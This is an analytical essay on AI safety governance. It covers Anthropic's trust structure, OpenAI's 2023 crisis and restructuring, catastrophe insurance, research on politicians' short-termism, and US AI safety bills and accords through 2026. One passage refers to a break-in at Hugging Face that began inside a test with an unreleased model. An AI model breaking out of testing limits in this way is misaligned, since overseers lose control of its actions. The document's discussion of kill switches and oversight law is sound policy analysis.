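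The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic's success, so they lose nothing from a costly delay, and for them k is mostly the trouble of a dispute with the founders. They also lose no money of their own if Anthropic causes a disaster, so their willingness to act depends on their sense of duty, their reputations and how well they understand the danger. Mowshowitz doubts that they understand it well and calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the three remaining trustees specializes in keeping AI systems under control. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, listed them in mid-2026 as Neil "Buddy" Shah, national security expert Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank.

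Trustees have also served for less time than the founders. Of the five people Anthropic chose in 2023, only Shah was still a trustee by mid-2026, while all seven founders had been with the company since 2021. One of those who left, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, went to lead the US government's AI Safety Institute. Under the original rules, trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company.

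Anthropic's trust was slow to use its main power. According to TIME, it was due to gain the right to elect a majority of directors in November 2024, but Anthropic did not announce a trust-elected majority until April 2026. Fried and Reiter count Daniela Amodei among the four directors in that majority. Another of the four, Jay Kreps, left in May, leaving three of them on a board of six.

Once most founders have left and their special share is gone, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. This will slow down any investor who wants to replace directors, but the trust will already control most seats, so staggering would matter more if the trust later lost its share. Once the board has split, founders who may have cared about safety for decades will no longer choose directors, so the character of future trustees will matter more than it does now.

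Anthropic has given up some revenue under this leadership. The Straits Times reports that the company limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and chose not to build image and video generators to keep computing power for research and safety. Nobody outside the company knows whether the trust influenced these decisions, and the founders may have wanted them anyway. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

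Control over shareholder votes also doesn't give a company the cash to pay its suppliers. By the Los Angeles Times' count, Anthropic has promised roughly $500 billion to suppliers of chips and computing power, much of it due even if the company doesn't use what it has ordered. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. That would comfortably cover a short delay, but a long one would make the payments harder to meet.

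Anthropic's design therefore gives the founders a longer horizon and lets directors pursue a wider goal, but it leaves most of the power with the people who already ran the company. Investors can hardly stop the founders from slowing down, though the outcome is much less certain if the trustees want to slow down and the founders don't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that a leadership crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic too.

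### OpenAI before and after 2023

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it moved its business into a company that could take investors' money and capped their profits, but the nonprofit's directors kept full control. They had a duty to develop safe AI for humanity's benefit and no obligation to earn a profit. OpenAI told investors that they might be wise to think of their investment as a donation.

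On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Fried and Reiter write that the directors accused him of not being consistently candid with them, and that safety concerns seem to have been part of the reason for the dismissal. Microsoft owned 49% of the business but learned of the decision only minutes beforehand. Within three days, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Many of them owned valuable shares in OpenAI. Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November, and most of the directors who had opposed him left the board.

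The directors were legally well insulated. Investors could not remove them, and the directors were apparently free to let the company fail if its mission required it. But they could not make the staff stay, and a board has little left to control if an AI developer loses its researchers. Anthropic's founders may be in a stronger position, because many employees chose the company for its stance on safety. But if those employees also own shares, a long delay would test how much money they are willing to lose.

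Fried and Reiter argue that the directors made OpenAI less safe, because Altman stayed and several safety-minded researchers later left. They compare the case with Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker whose independent directors could override its parent company, Unilever. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew an Israeli company's license to sell the ice cream, and Unilever responded by giving that company permanent rights. Fried and Reiter warn that such directors can defeat their own purpose by doing too much, whereas critics usually worry that they will do too little.

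Two episodes are not enough to show that guardians usually fail. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if its directors had never acted, or whether the researchers would have left anyway. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to investors would have caused the crisis, but such directors might also have kept quiet about a real danger.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control and leave it as a large shareholder. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee the nonprofit, had to approve the change. After talks with them, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan. It became a public benefit corporation in October 2025 under several conditions:

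- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business, although it owns only 26% of the shares.
- When directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission and must ignore investors' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even when the model meets the company's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the business's board, and most of that board must be independent of management.

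On paper, OpenAI's rules protect safety spending more strongly than Anthropic's. Anthropic's directors may weigh the $80 million that tests would cost shareholders, while OpenAI's must ignore that cost on questions of safety. Investors have little power to resist. They can remove up to a third of the directors in a year if they have two-thirds of the votes not held by the Foundation, but the Foundation can immediately choose the replacements.

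The weakness is that mostly the same people run the business and apply the rules to it. All but one of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, were due to sit on the business's board as well. Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board, and that it is hardly more constrained than the one in 2023. The Foundation would also lose $2.6 billion if a delay took $10 billion off OpenAI's value. Its directors don't keep that money, but they would have less to give to causes they care about. Anthropic's trust avoids this conflict because its share has no economic value.

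The two attorneys general can step in if the Foundation neglects its mission, which gives OpenAI an outside supervisor that Anthropic's trust lacks. But Fried and Reiter question whether the attorneys general have the will or resources to do so. Fried also thinks OpenAI might ask them to relax the conditions if its structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price. The 2025 agreement changed the goal directors must pursue on safety, but the value of that change depends on officials continuing to insist on it.

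### When the founder is the one who resists

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg already has the kind of control that Anthropic's founders have arranged for themselves, yet he opposes slowing AI development. A founder with secure control can act on a long-term view of AI, but that view may favor speed.

Meta's record on children's safety shows another way founder control can fail. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. For years it had resisted shareholder activists who raised the issue at annual meetings. Zuckerberg ran the company both when they complained and when Meta agreed to pay, so a short tenure cannot explain the resistance. He may have thought the activists were wrong. Discounting could also have made the eventual cost look small, since at a 10% interest rate $18 billion due in ten years is worth about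 $6.9 billion today.

In that case, some outside investors wanted more caution than the founder did, the reverse of what supporters of founder control often assume. Taking power from investors protects safety spending only if the founder values safety more than they do.

Spreading control among several founders makes a company less dependent on one person's judgment. SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Elon Musk, whereas at Anthropic four of the seven founders must agree on how to use their special share. If one became reckless or lost interest in safety, the others could outvote them. But the seven have worked closely together for years and may share the same blind spots.

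### Charging for risk before the accident

Insurance can give a developer a financial reason to pay for safety now, whoever controls its board. Suppose a developer buys a policy that pays $10 billion if its model causes a disaster, and extra tests would cut the yearly chance of a claim from 2% to 1%. The insurer's expected payments would fall from $200 million to $100 million a year. If the insurer passes the saving on, the premium falls by $100 million a year, and tests that cost $60 million pay for themselves within the first year. The company doesn't need a new goal or a longer horizon to fund them, because the premium already charges it for the risk of a later loss.

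Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else will pay for the damage. Trout writes that insurers can counter this by making the company bear part of each loss, inspecting its work, or refusing cover unless it follows a safety code. Some insurers also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules. Insurance makes accidents rarer only if these efforts outweigh the extra carelessness.

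An insurance premium reflects only what the insurer might have to pay. Suppose safety tests reduce the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, and the developer's insurance covers $10 billion of the damage. The tests would prevent $10 billion in expected harm each year but save the developer only $100 million in premiums. No insurer could pay for the largest disasters, and nobody could collect after human extinction.

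Insurers can be short-sighted too, and Trout notes that some have charged too little to win customers. With a 2% yearly chance of a claim, an insurer that sold the original $10 billion policy for $120 million a year would lose an average of $80 million a year. But it would have about an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim, in which case it would collect $1.2 billion and look well run. A more careful rival that charged $200 million a year would probably lose the business long before anyone learned which price was right. Other insurers have encouraged clients to adopt safety measures for show or to hide information that might be used against them in court.

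Trout proposes that developers buy their compulsory catastrophe insurance from a single specialist insurer they jointly own. Without competitors, the insurer would have less reason to underprice its cover. Because each developer would share the cost of the others' accidents, it would have a reason to want their safety work inspected. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone, since such an insurer could hardly discipline its only customer. A jointly owned insurer could have a milder version of the same problem if its members all preferred low premiums and easy inspections.

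## What studies of politicians and officials show about long-term costs

A law requiring AI developers to buy catastrophe insurance would impose a safety cost on them, and legislators and officials would have to accept the political trouble of passing and enforcing it. Researchers have studied similar choices by politicians and officials, mostly about floods, bridges, city debt and inflation. People understand these problems better than the dangers of advanced AI and disagree about them less, so some of the results apply to AI better than others.

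### Whether voters reward prevention

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested the common claim that voters ignore prevention. They matched federal spending on natural disasters to the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in 3,141 counties, comparing each county with itself over time.

When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparation, such as flood protection, won no measurable support, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each $1 of it prevented about $15 of later damage. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparation.

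Forgetfulness doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Voters rewarded relief from earlier in a president's term about as much as relief from the final year, and they ignored preparation even when the government started and finished the work within one term. They also rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, not collective help such as clearing debris. They may therefore have been rewarding payments to individuals rather than choosing relief over prevention. AI safety tests would be at the same disadvantage as flood defenses, because voters receive no payment from either.

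Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) object in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that election results can't show what voters want, because voters may never hear about preparation. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% preferred the reverse. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. The answers changed little in a second survey in 2023, when fewer people were worried about Covid-19.

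Respondents also judged imaginary governors running for re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief, and others had refused to. Spending more on prevention raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

Gilens and colleagues also found 11 real proposals on preparing for natural disasters that state legislatures had put to voters in general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of such proposals on all subjects over a similar period. One more defeat would have lowered the figure to 73%, and some of the votes followed a disaster, so the comparison shows only that prevention isn't unusually unpopular.

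Both studies can be right if voters like prevention but rarely notice it. Everyone in the survey knew what the governor had done, but few residents hear when engineers strengthen a levee. A legislator who campaigns on AI testing might therefore win votes that a colleague who supports it quietly would not.

But the survey also made the benefits of prevention look more certain than those of AI testing would. It defined prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which implies that the spending works. Many people doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe, or that tests would make one less likely. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short says voters are unlikely to punish spending that isn't wasteful, has bipartisan support, and comes with an explanation of the suffering it would avoid. An AI safety law could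 easily fail to win bipartisan support.

Voters may also ask who gains from a safety law. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes a laboratory experiment with students in groups of five. Trust fell when participants knew that leaders could profit from the prevention policies they supported. Voters might be similarly suspicious of a testing law that the largest AI developers had asked for.

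A disaster can make prevention popular for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. The measure won 67% in Los Angeles County and 56% in Orange County, although most of the spending would not directly help either county. So voters will sometimes pay to protect strangers, at least within their own state. In New Orleans, 30% of residents named flood defenses among their top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006, but by mid-2008 only 2% of voters named them as the top concern. The two polls were worded differently, which may exaggerate the fall. Even so, supporters of AI safety laws may have only a year or two after an accident to pass them.

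### What politicians believe about voters

Politicians have to rely on their impressions of what voters want, and they may underestimate the demand for prevention. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed US state legislators and members of the public. The public was as interested in preparation as in relief, but legislators believed their constituents cared more about relief.

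Politicians in other countries also see voters as impatient. Researchers asked 982 national and regional politicians in 11 countries and roughly 12,000 citizens the same questions. On a scale from 0 to 10, politicians placed voters well over a point closer to the short-term end than citizens did. Citizens were no more likely than politicians to describe voters as knowledgeable, which suggests they weren't simply flattering themselves. But politicians have more experience of what wins elections, so the gap doesn't show which group is right.

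These beliefs are correlated with politicians' decisions. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, asked Canadian local politicians to choose between two plans for a crumbling bridge. Quick repairs would keep it open for another ten years. A new bridge would last at least sixty years, but building it would disrupt traffic for five years. Three yearly surveys produced 2,456 answers, and most politicians chose the new bridge every year.

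In the second and third surveys, the researchers shortened the stated repair time and described the traffic jams and public frustration more vividly. Support for the new bridge fell by about 12 percentage points. It fell by a similar amount among the 629 politicians who answered both versions, so a change in who took part doesn't explain the drop.

Politicians who thought voters focus on the short term were 16 points less likely to choose the new bridge than those who thought voters focus on the long term. Politicians who like long-term projects may assume that voters do too, so the belief may not have caused the choice. But if it did, better information about public opinion could make politicians more willing to accept safety costs, even if their terms of office stayed the same.

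The date of the next election made no measurable difference to the choice. This counts against the theory that legislators become more short-sighted as elections approach, although Canadian local politicians usually win re-election and so have less to fear than many members of Congress. The benefit of the new bridge was also certain and visible to the voters who had put up with the traffic. A legislator who supports AI testing can't promise that it will prevent anything, and many of the people it might protect live abroad.

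### Lotteries for longer terms

Comparing legislators who have long terms with those who have short ones is misleading, because the two groups may differ in other ways. US senators, for example, have longer terms than House members, but they also represent larger areas and have often had longer careers. Assigning term lengths by lottery solves this problem. The two groups should then be alike on average in ability, ambition and patience, so any large difference in behavior probably comes from the length of their terms.

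Argentina held such a lottery after its return to democracy in December 1983. The constitution required half of the lower house to face election every two years, but all 254 deputies had just won their seats at the same time. In January 1984, a draw gave half of them two-year terms and the other half four-year terms. *Term Length and Political Performance* (Dal Bó and Rossi, 2008), later published as *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (2011), compared the two groups over the two years they served together.

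They measured attendance and speeches in the chamber, committee attendance, work on committee bills, how many bills each deputy introduced, and how many of those became law. Deputies with four-year terms did more on all six measures, though not every difference was statistically significant. A later lottery among 71 senators, who drew terms of two, four or six years, gave broadly similar results.

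Senators with six-year terms also did more than those with four-year terms during their first two years, when neither group was campaigning. This suggests that deputies with short terms didn't do less only because they had an election to fight. Dal Bó and Rossi conclude that legislators put in more work when they expect to be around for the results. Bills took an average of 327 days to pass, nearly half of a two-year term, and only a quarter of the deputies won re-election. Term length mattered less for deputies with safe seats, who could expect to stay anyway.

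This result contradicts the simplest version of Ferejohn's theory, in which more frequent elections make politicians work harder. It also suggests that a legislator with a longer term would have more reason to learn about AI and spend months bargaining over a testing law. That legislator would also have more reason to work on other subjects, such as farm subsidies. The lottery studies measured how hard legislators worked, not whether their bills would help people decades later.

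Arkansas, Illinois and Texas hold similar lotteries for their state senates. After redistricting, every seat comes up for election, and chance decides which senators serve two years before the next election and which serve four. Titiunik (2016), in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, compared the two groups over the following two years.

| Senate | Votes missed, two-year terms | Votes missed, four-year terms | Bills introduced, two-year terms | Bills introduced, four-year terms |
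|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 1993–95 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 50.2 | 50.7 |
| Texas, 2003 | 2.9% | 1.1% | 60.1 | 76.9 |
| Arkansas, 2003 | 3.1% | 3.7% | 20.6 | 30.7 |
| Illinois, 2003 | 11.1% | 10.7% | 80.0 | 67.6 |

In Texas, senators with short terms missed significantly more votes in both periods. In Arkansas, they introduced a third fewer bills. The 2003 gap in bills in Texas might be due to chance, and so might the differences in Illinois, where the lottery assigns terms to only three groups of districts. The most consistent result was that senators with short terms did not vote more in line with their districts, although defenders of frequent elections expect them to.

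Senators with short terms also raised more money as their elections approached. In Illinois they collected an average of about $239,000 in the last six months, while those with long terms collected $102,000. Shorter terms could therefore make legislators more dependent on donors, which would be a problem for AI safety if the AI industry were a large donor.

Titiunik warns that results from these lotteries can't be used to predict what would happen if a state lengthened every senator's term. A senator with a four-year term can benefit when colleagues with shorter terms are busy campaigning, and that advantage would disappear if everyone had four years. The longest term in any of these lotteries was six years, so they also can't show whether a ten-year term would lead legislators to work more or let them neglect voters.

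### Legislators and governors who cannot run again

Arkansas limits how long its senators may serve, so the draw that set their term lengths also affected who could run again later. Titiunik and Feher (2018), in *Legislative behaviour absent re-election incentives*, used this draw to compare senators in their final term with others who could run once more. They found no clear difference on five measures, including bills passed and votes missed. With only 64 senators, they could rule out very large falls in effort on most measures, but not moderate or small ones.

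Fouirnaies and Hall (2021), in *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, reached a different result with much more data. They used records of 780,000 bills and 16 million votes to follow more than 6,000 state legislators over about thirty years, and examined how each legislator's behavior changed once term limits barred them from seeking re-election. On average, legislators then sponsored fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes. Where the law let legislators return after a break, the effect was much larger among those who never ran again.

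The two studies may not conflict. Suppose senators introduce 25 bills on average, a typical senator is about 12 bills above or below that, and a final term reduces the average by 2.5. With 32 senators in each group, chance would produce a gap of more than 3 bills about a third of the time, so researchers would probably miss the effect. With 3,000 in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap of even 1 bill.

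Legislators did less work in their last term, but Fouirnaies and Hall found little sign that they changed their political positions. A retiring legislator who opposed AI testing will probably still oppose it, and one who supported it may do less to get it passed. This gives only weak support to the idea that retirement frees politicians to impose unpopular safety costs.

Governors have more control over policy, and their decisions do seem to change when they cannot run again. Timothy Besley and Anne Case (1995) studied US governors from 1950 to 1986 and found that taxes and spending rose under Democratic governors who were barred from running again. Those governors apparently held taxes down while they still needed votes. This fits the view that politicians are more willing to impose costs when they cannot be re-elected, although higher spending isn't necessarily spending on the future.

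John List and Daniel Sturm (2006) studied something closer to prevention, state spending on the environment between 1960 and 2000. Governors who could run again spent more than those who couldn't in states where many people belonged to environmental groups, and less in states where few did. The hope of re-election moved governors towards what the voters who cared most about the issue wanted.

If AI safety works the same way, wanting re-election will push legislators towards testing where committed voters want it, and away from testing where the committed voters work for the industry or fear losing jobs. But pollution was already visible in many of these states, and people had organized against it. Fewer people may vote on AI safety alone, because an AI catastrophe hasn't happened yet.

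### Appointed officials and elected ones

Some California cities elect their treasurers, who manage the city's cash and borrowing, and others appoint them to do the same job, which allows a fairly direct comparison. Alexander Whalley (2013) found that appointing the treasurer cut a city's borrowing costs by 13% to 23%. Few voters can judge whether a treasurer refinanced a bond at the right time, so an elected treasurer has little to gain from doing it well. The result resembles Besley's finding that elected electricity regulators kept bills low but that power cuts were more common under them.

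Appointed treasurers' advantage may come from skill rather than patience, since a city that appoints its treasurer can require financial training. A city council can also check the treasurer's work almost immediately by comparing the city's interest rate with those of similar cities. An AI regulator's work would be much harder to check.

Elections can make officials more cautious. Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon (2004) studied 22,095 criminal cases in Pennsylvania, where judges must periodically win voters' approval to stay in office. Judges gave longer sentences as those votes approached, adding at least 1,818 years of prison time in total. Voters hear about a freed prisoner who commits another crime, but rarely about one whom a judge kept in prison too long.

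An AI regulator who had to face voters might likewise be too strict, if voters were more likely to hear about a dangerous release than about a useful product that never appeared. Healy and Malhotra make a related point about airport security, a highly visible form of prevention that may have received too much money after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But released prisoners commit crimes often enough for judges to fear another case. Without a serious AI accident in recent memory, voters might complain more about the missing product than about the danger.

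### Central banks and their critics

Central banks are the most studied case of insulation from elections. In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, compared with 7.6% in New Zealand and 8.5% in Spain, which had the least independent ones. Countries with more independent central banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment on average.

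The political economist Adam Posen objected that central bank independence may not be the cause of low inflation. In his view, some countries have both because a powerful financial industry that dislikes inflation defends them. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) compared a larger group of countries and found that independence had almost no relation to inflation once they accounted for other differences, such as openness to trade.

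If Posen is right that an independent agency needs a powerful industry behind it, an AI regulator would start at a disadvantage, because the industry with the most at stake would often bear the cost of its decisions. Insurers might support strict testing if they had to cover the losses, but a few insurers would be a much weaker ally than the banks and bondholders who want low inflation.

Legal protection also does little if governments ignore it. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) found that legal protection for the central bank was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing countries, where inflation was higher if the head of the bank changed more often. Some of these governments may have dismissed the head because inflation was already high, so turnover could have been a result of inflation as well as a cause. Even so, the study is a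 reason to check how often an AI agency's leaders leave, as well as how the law protects them.

Officials who are well protected from voters can control inflation and still guard poorly against rare disasters. Before 2008 the US Federal Reserve, whose leaders had such protection, kept inflation low but was slow to use its power to set stricter mortgage standards. The official inquiry into the financial crisis called this a pivotal failure. Many of the Federal Reserve's leaders did not believe that the danger was serious. The case shows that insulation can't make up for a wrong judgment about a disputed risk, but it doesn't show that elected politicians would have done better, since they largely missed the danger too.

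### Measuring patience directly

All these studies infer patience from behavior, which also depends on ability, information and outside pressure. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues tested serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel directly, giving them the same kinds of decisions as ordinary citizens. The politicians discounted future outcomes differently from citizens, so surveys of the public can't replace tests of legislators.

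Holding office did not keep the politicians from making common mistakes. They were more likely than citizens to keep putting resources into a failing project because they had already spent so much on it, and more likely to stick with a policy when the researchers described it as the existing one. If current law lets developers release models without outside tests, this preference for existing policy could delay a law requiring them, even if legislators are patient. The same preference would help keep such a law in force after it took effect.

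A separate experiment by Sheffer and Loewen found that an upcoming election had only a small effect on how politicians discounted the future. This result and the bridge study suggest that the timing of elections affects individual politicians less than the theories imply.

Patience may matter more for agreements between countries. Emilie Hafner-Burton and colleagues (2014) tested 92 American policy professionals and asked them about hypothetical trade treaties. The more patient ones were more likely to prefer treaties with many countries and larger gains later. A treaty to slow AI development would involve a similar choice, although negotiators can usually count the gains from trade, and countries can recover if a trade treaty fails.

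Researchers have also measured the patience of business leaders, but using different questions. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Manju Puri (2013) gave psychological tests to senior executives and found that chief executives' patience was related to how their companies paid them. Pay may have shaped their patience, or executives may have chosen companies whose pay suited them.

A survey from the early 1990s allows a rough comparison between companies and government. James Poterba and Lawrence Summers asked the chief executives of large US companies what return they required from new investments, and the average was 12.2% a year after inflation. In 2003, the White House told US agencies to discount the future effects of regulations at 3% and 7%.

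Suppose a safety measure would prevent $100 million of harm in ten years. A company that discounts at 12.2% would value that benefit at about $32 million today, while an agency would value it at $51 million using a 7% rate or $74 million using 3%. If the measure cost $40 million, the company would therefore reject it and the agency would approve it at either rate, even if all the harm would fall on the company.

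The agencies were following instructions, so this doesn't prove that officials are more patient than executives. Companies may also require high returns partly to correct for managers who promise too much. No published study appears to have compared the patience of executives, directors, officials and legislators using the same test.

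## How officials and legislators have acted on AI safety costs

Since 2024, American legislators, governors and appointed officials have had to decide who should pay for AI safety. Almost every measure they have considered puts the cost on AI developers. Their decisions are therefore good evidence of whether they will risk votes or donations to impose safety costs, but poor evidence of whether they would spend public money on safety.

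The table lists the main measures. The details of the federal bills come from Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The January deadline in the White House accord comes from a government statement that Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quotes in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

| Measure | Who pays | Status and start | Does it bind? |
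|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of the most expensive models | Vetoed in September 2024 | It would have |
| Senate vote on blocking state AI laws (2025) | Nobody directly; developers pay if states pass laws | July 2025 | It left states free to act |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Large frontier developers | In force since January 2026 | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
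| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Large frontier developers | Starts in January 2027 | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's frontier AI law (2026) | Frontier developers, including the cost of audits | Passed in 2026 | Yes |
| White House accord (September 2026) | The six companies that signed | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | No |
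| FRONTIER Act, as revised in November 2026 | Developers | Not passed | It would, but without federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Developers, who would need approval before a release | Not passed | It would |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, late 2026) | Developers; the government would supply evaluators | Not passed; most rules would start 18 months after it became law | It would |

### What two governors would sign

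SB 1047, by the San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers assess their most expensive models for catastrophic risks, add safeguards and pay outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that California could not wait for a disaster before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone would use them in risky settings.

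A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. This law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but does not require them to hire auditors. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), bills in California, New York and Michigan focused more on transparency and less on liability after the veto. Newsom may have been no more willing to impose safety costs in 2025 than in 2024, since the new bill required much less.

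The penalties are also small compared with the cost of serious testing. Suppose a developer saves $100 million by skipping tests it promised in its published safety plan. If California treated this as ten violations, it could collect at most $10 million.

New York's legislature also passed an AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, with Alex Bores as lead sponsor. Governor Kathy Hochul, who was running for re-election, signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

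In both states, a Democratic legislature passed a stricter bill than a Democratic governor would accept. This may be because legislators are more willing than executives to impose safety costs. It may also be because a legislator who expects the governor to veto or soften a bill can vote for it without having to defend its effects. Governors make the final decision, and voters will blame them if an employer leaves the state.

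Newsom has since moved towards stricter rules. He signed two laws in 2026 that set up a system of independent auditors, and in November he released recommendations that go beyond SB 1047 in some respects. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), under the recommendations the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. But Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would have to get most of this through the legislature and defend the costs.

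### What Congress has done

In 2025 Congress came close to preventing states from passing such laws. The House approved a ten-year block on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The Senate Commerce Committee worried that the block might break the Senate's budget rules, so it rewrote the provision to make compliance a condition of receiving certain federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the block from the bill.

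That vote imposed no safety cost on anyone. Senators could support it to protect children online, or because they disliked the federal government overruling their states. They also agreed less than the vote suggests, since Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for the block, voted to remove it once the block was clearly going to fail.

The next major attempt was the draft Great American AI Act, released in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It combined federal safety duties for developers with a three-year ban on state laws about how developers build models. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the technology policy think tank FPF, notes that an incident could count as critical under the draft even if it caused no harm. Regulators could then have learned from near misses, as aircraft makers do.

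The draft also authorized $100 million a year in taxpayer funding, for three years, for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is about 30 cents a year for each American. Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate spending law.

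The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill, so its drafters split it up. Eleven parts cleared the House Science Committee, but Saxena reported in September that none had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party.

After the November elections, Trahan rewrote the proposal to leave stricter state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Two stronger proposals followed. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, and let officials limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. The Office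 of Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the act's three sponsors, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that states could still adopt stronger rules.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but see its slow start as its biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

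A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would take effect sooner. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. It would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, with rules due within 90 days and fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it might not have covered that break-in, which began inside a test with an unreleased model. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

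The main obstacle to all these bills is that Democrats lack the votes to pass them alone. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, so they would need at least four Republican senators and then the president's signature. To override a veto, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and, in a full House, 31 Republican representatives.

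### What the White House and its appointees have done

Appointed officials can change course faster than Congress. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A year later, an executive order asked developers to give the government early access to new models. Hess (2026) questioned in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* whether the resulting reviews would be truly voluntary. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. If so, officials have already imposed something like the delay that Congress is still debating, though a future administration could drop it without a vote in Congress.

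In September 2026, President Trump signed a more modest accord with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which agreed to have internal and outside auditors assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the commitments as largely voluntary and notes that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The companies pay for the auditors, so the accord costs the administration little money and avoids conflict with the industry.

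The accord has the advantage of speed, because the companies promised to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while most of the SAFE AI Act's rules would start a year and a half after passage. But the accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor, so it may be least effective with the developers that most need checking.

### The 2026 elections

Two campaign groups have tried to make it politically riskier to oppose them on AI. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its funders include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has backing from Anthropic, wants stricter rules.

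Their biggest contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, where Micah Lasher beat Alex Bores by about 39% to 35%. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, and groups that favor AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting him, most of it from Public First's network.

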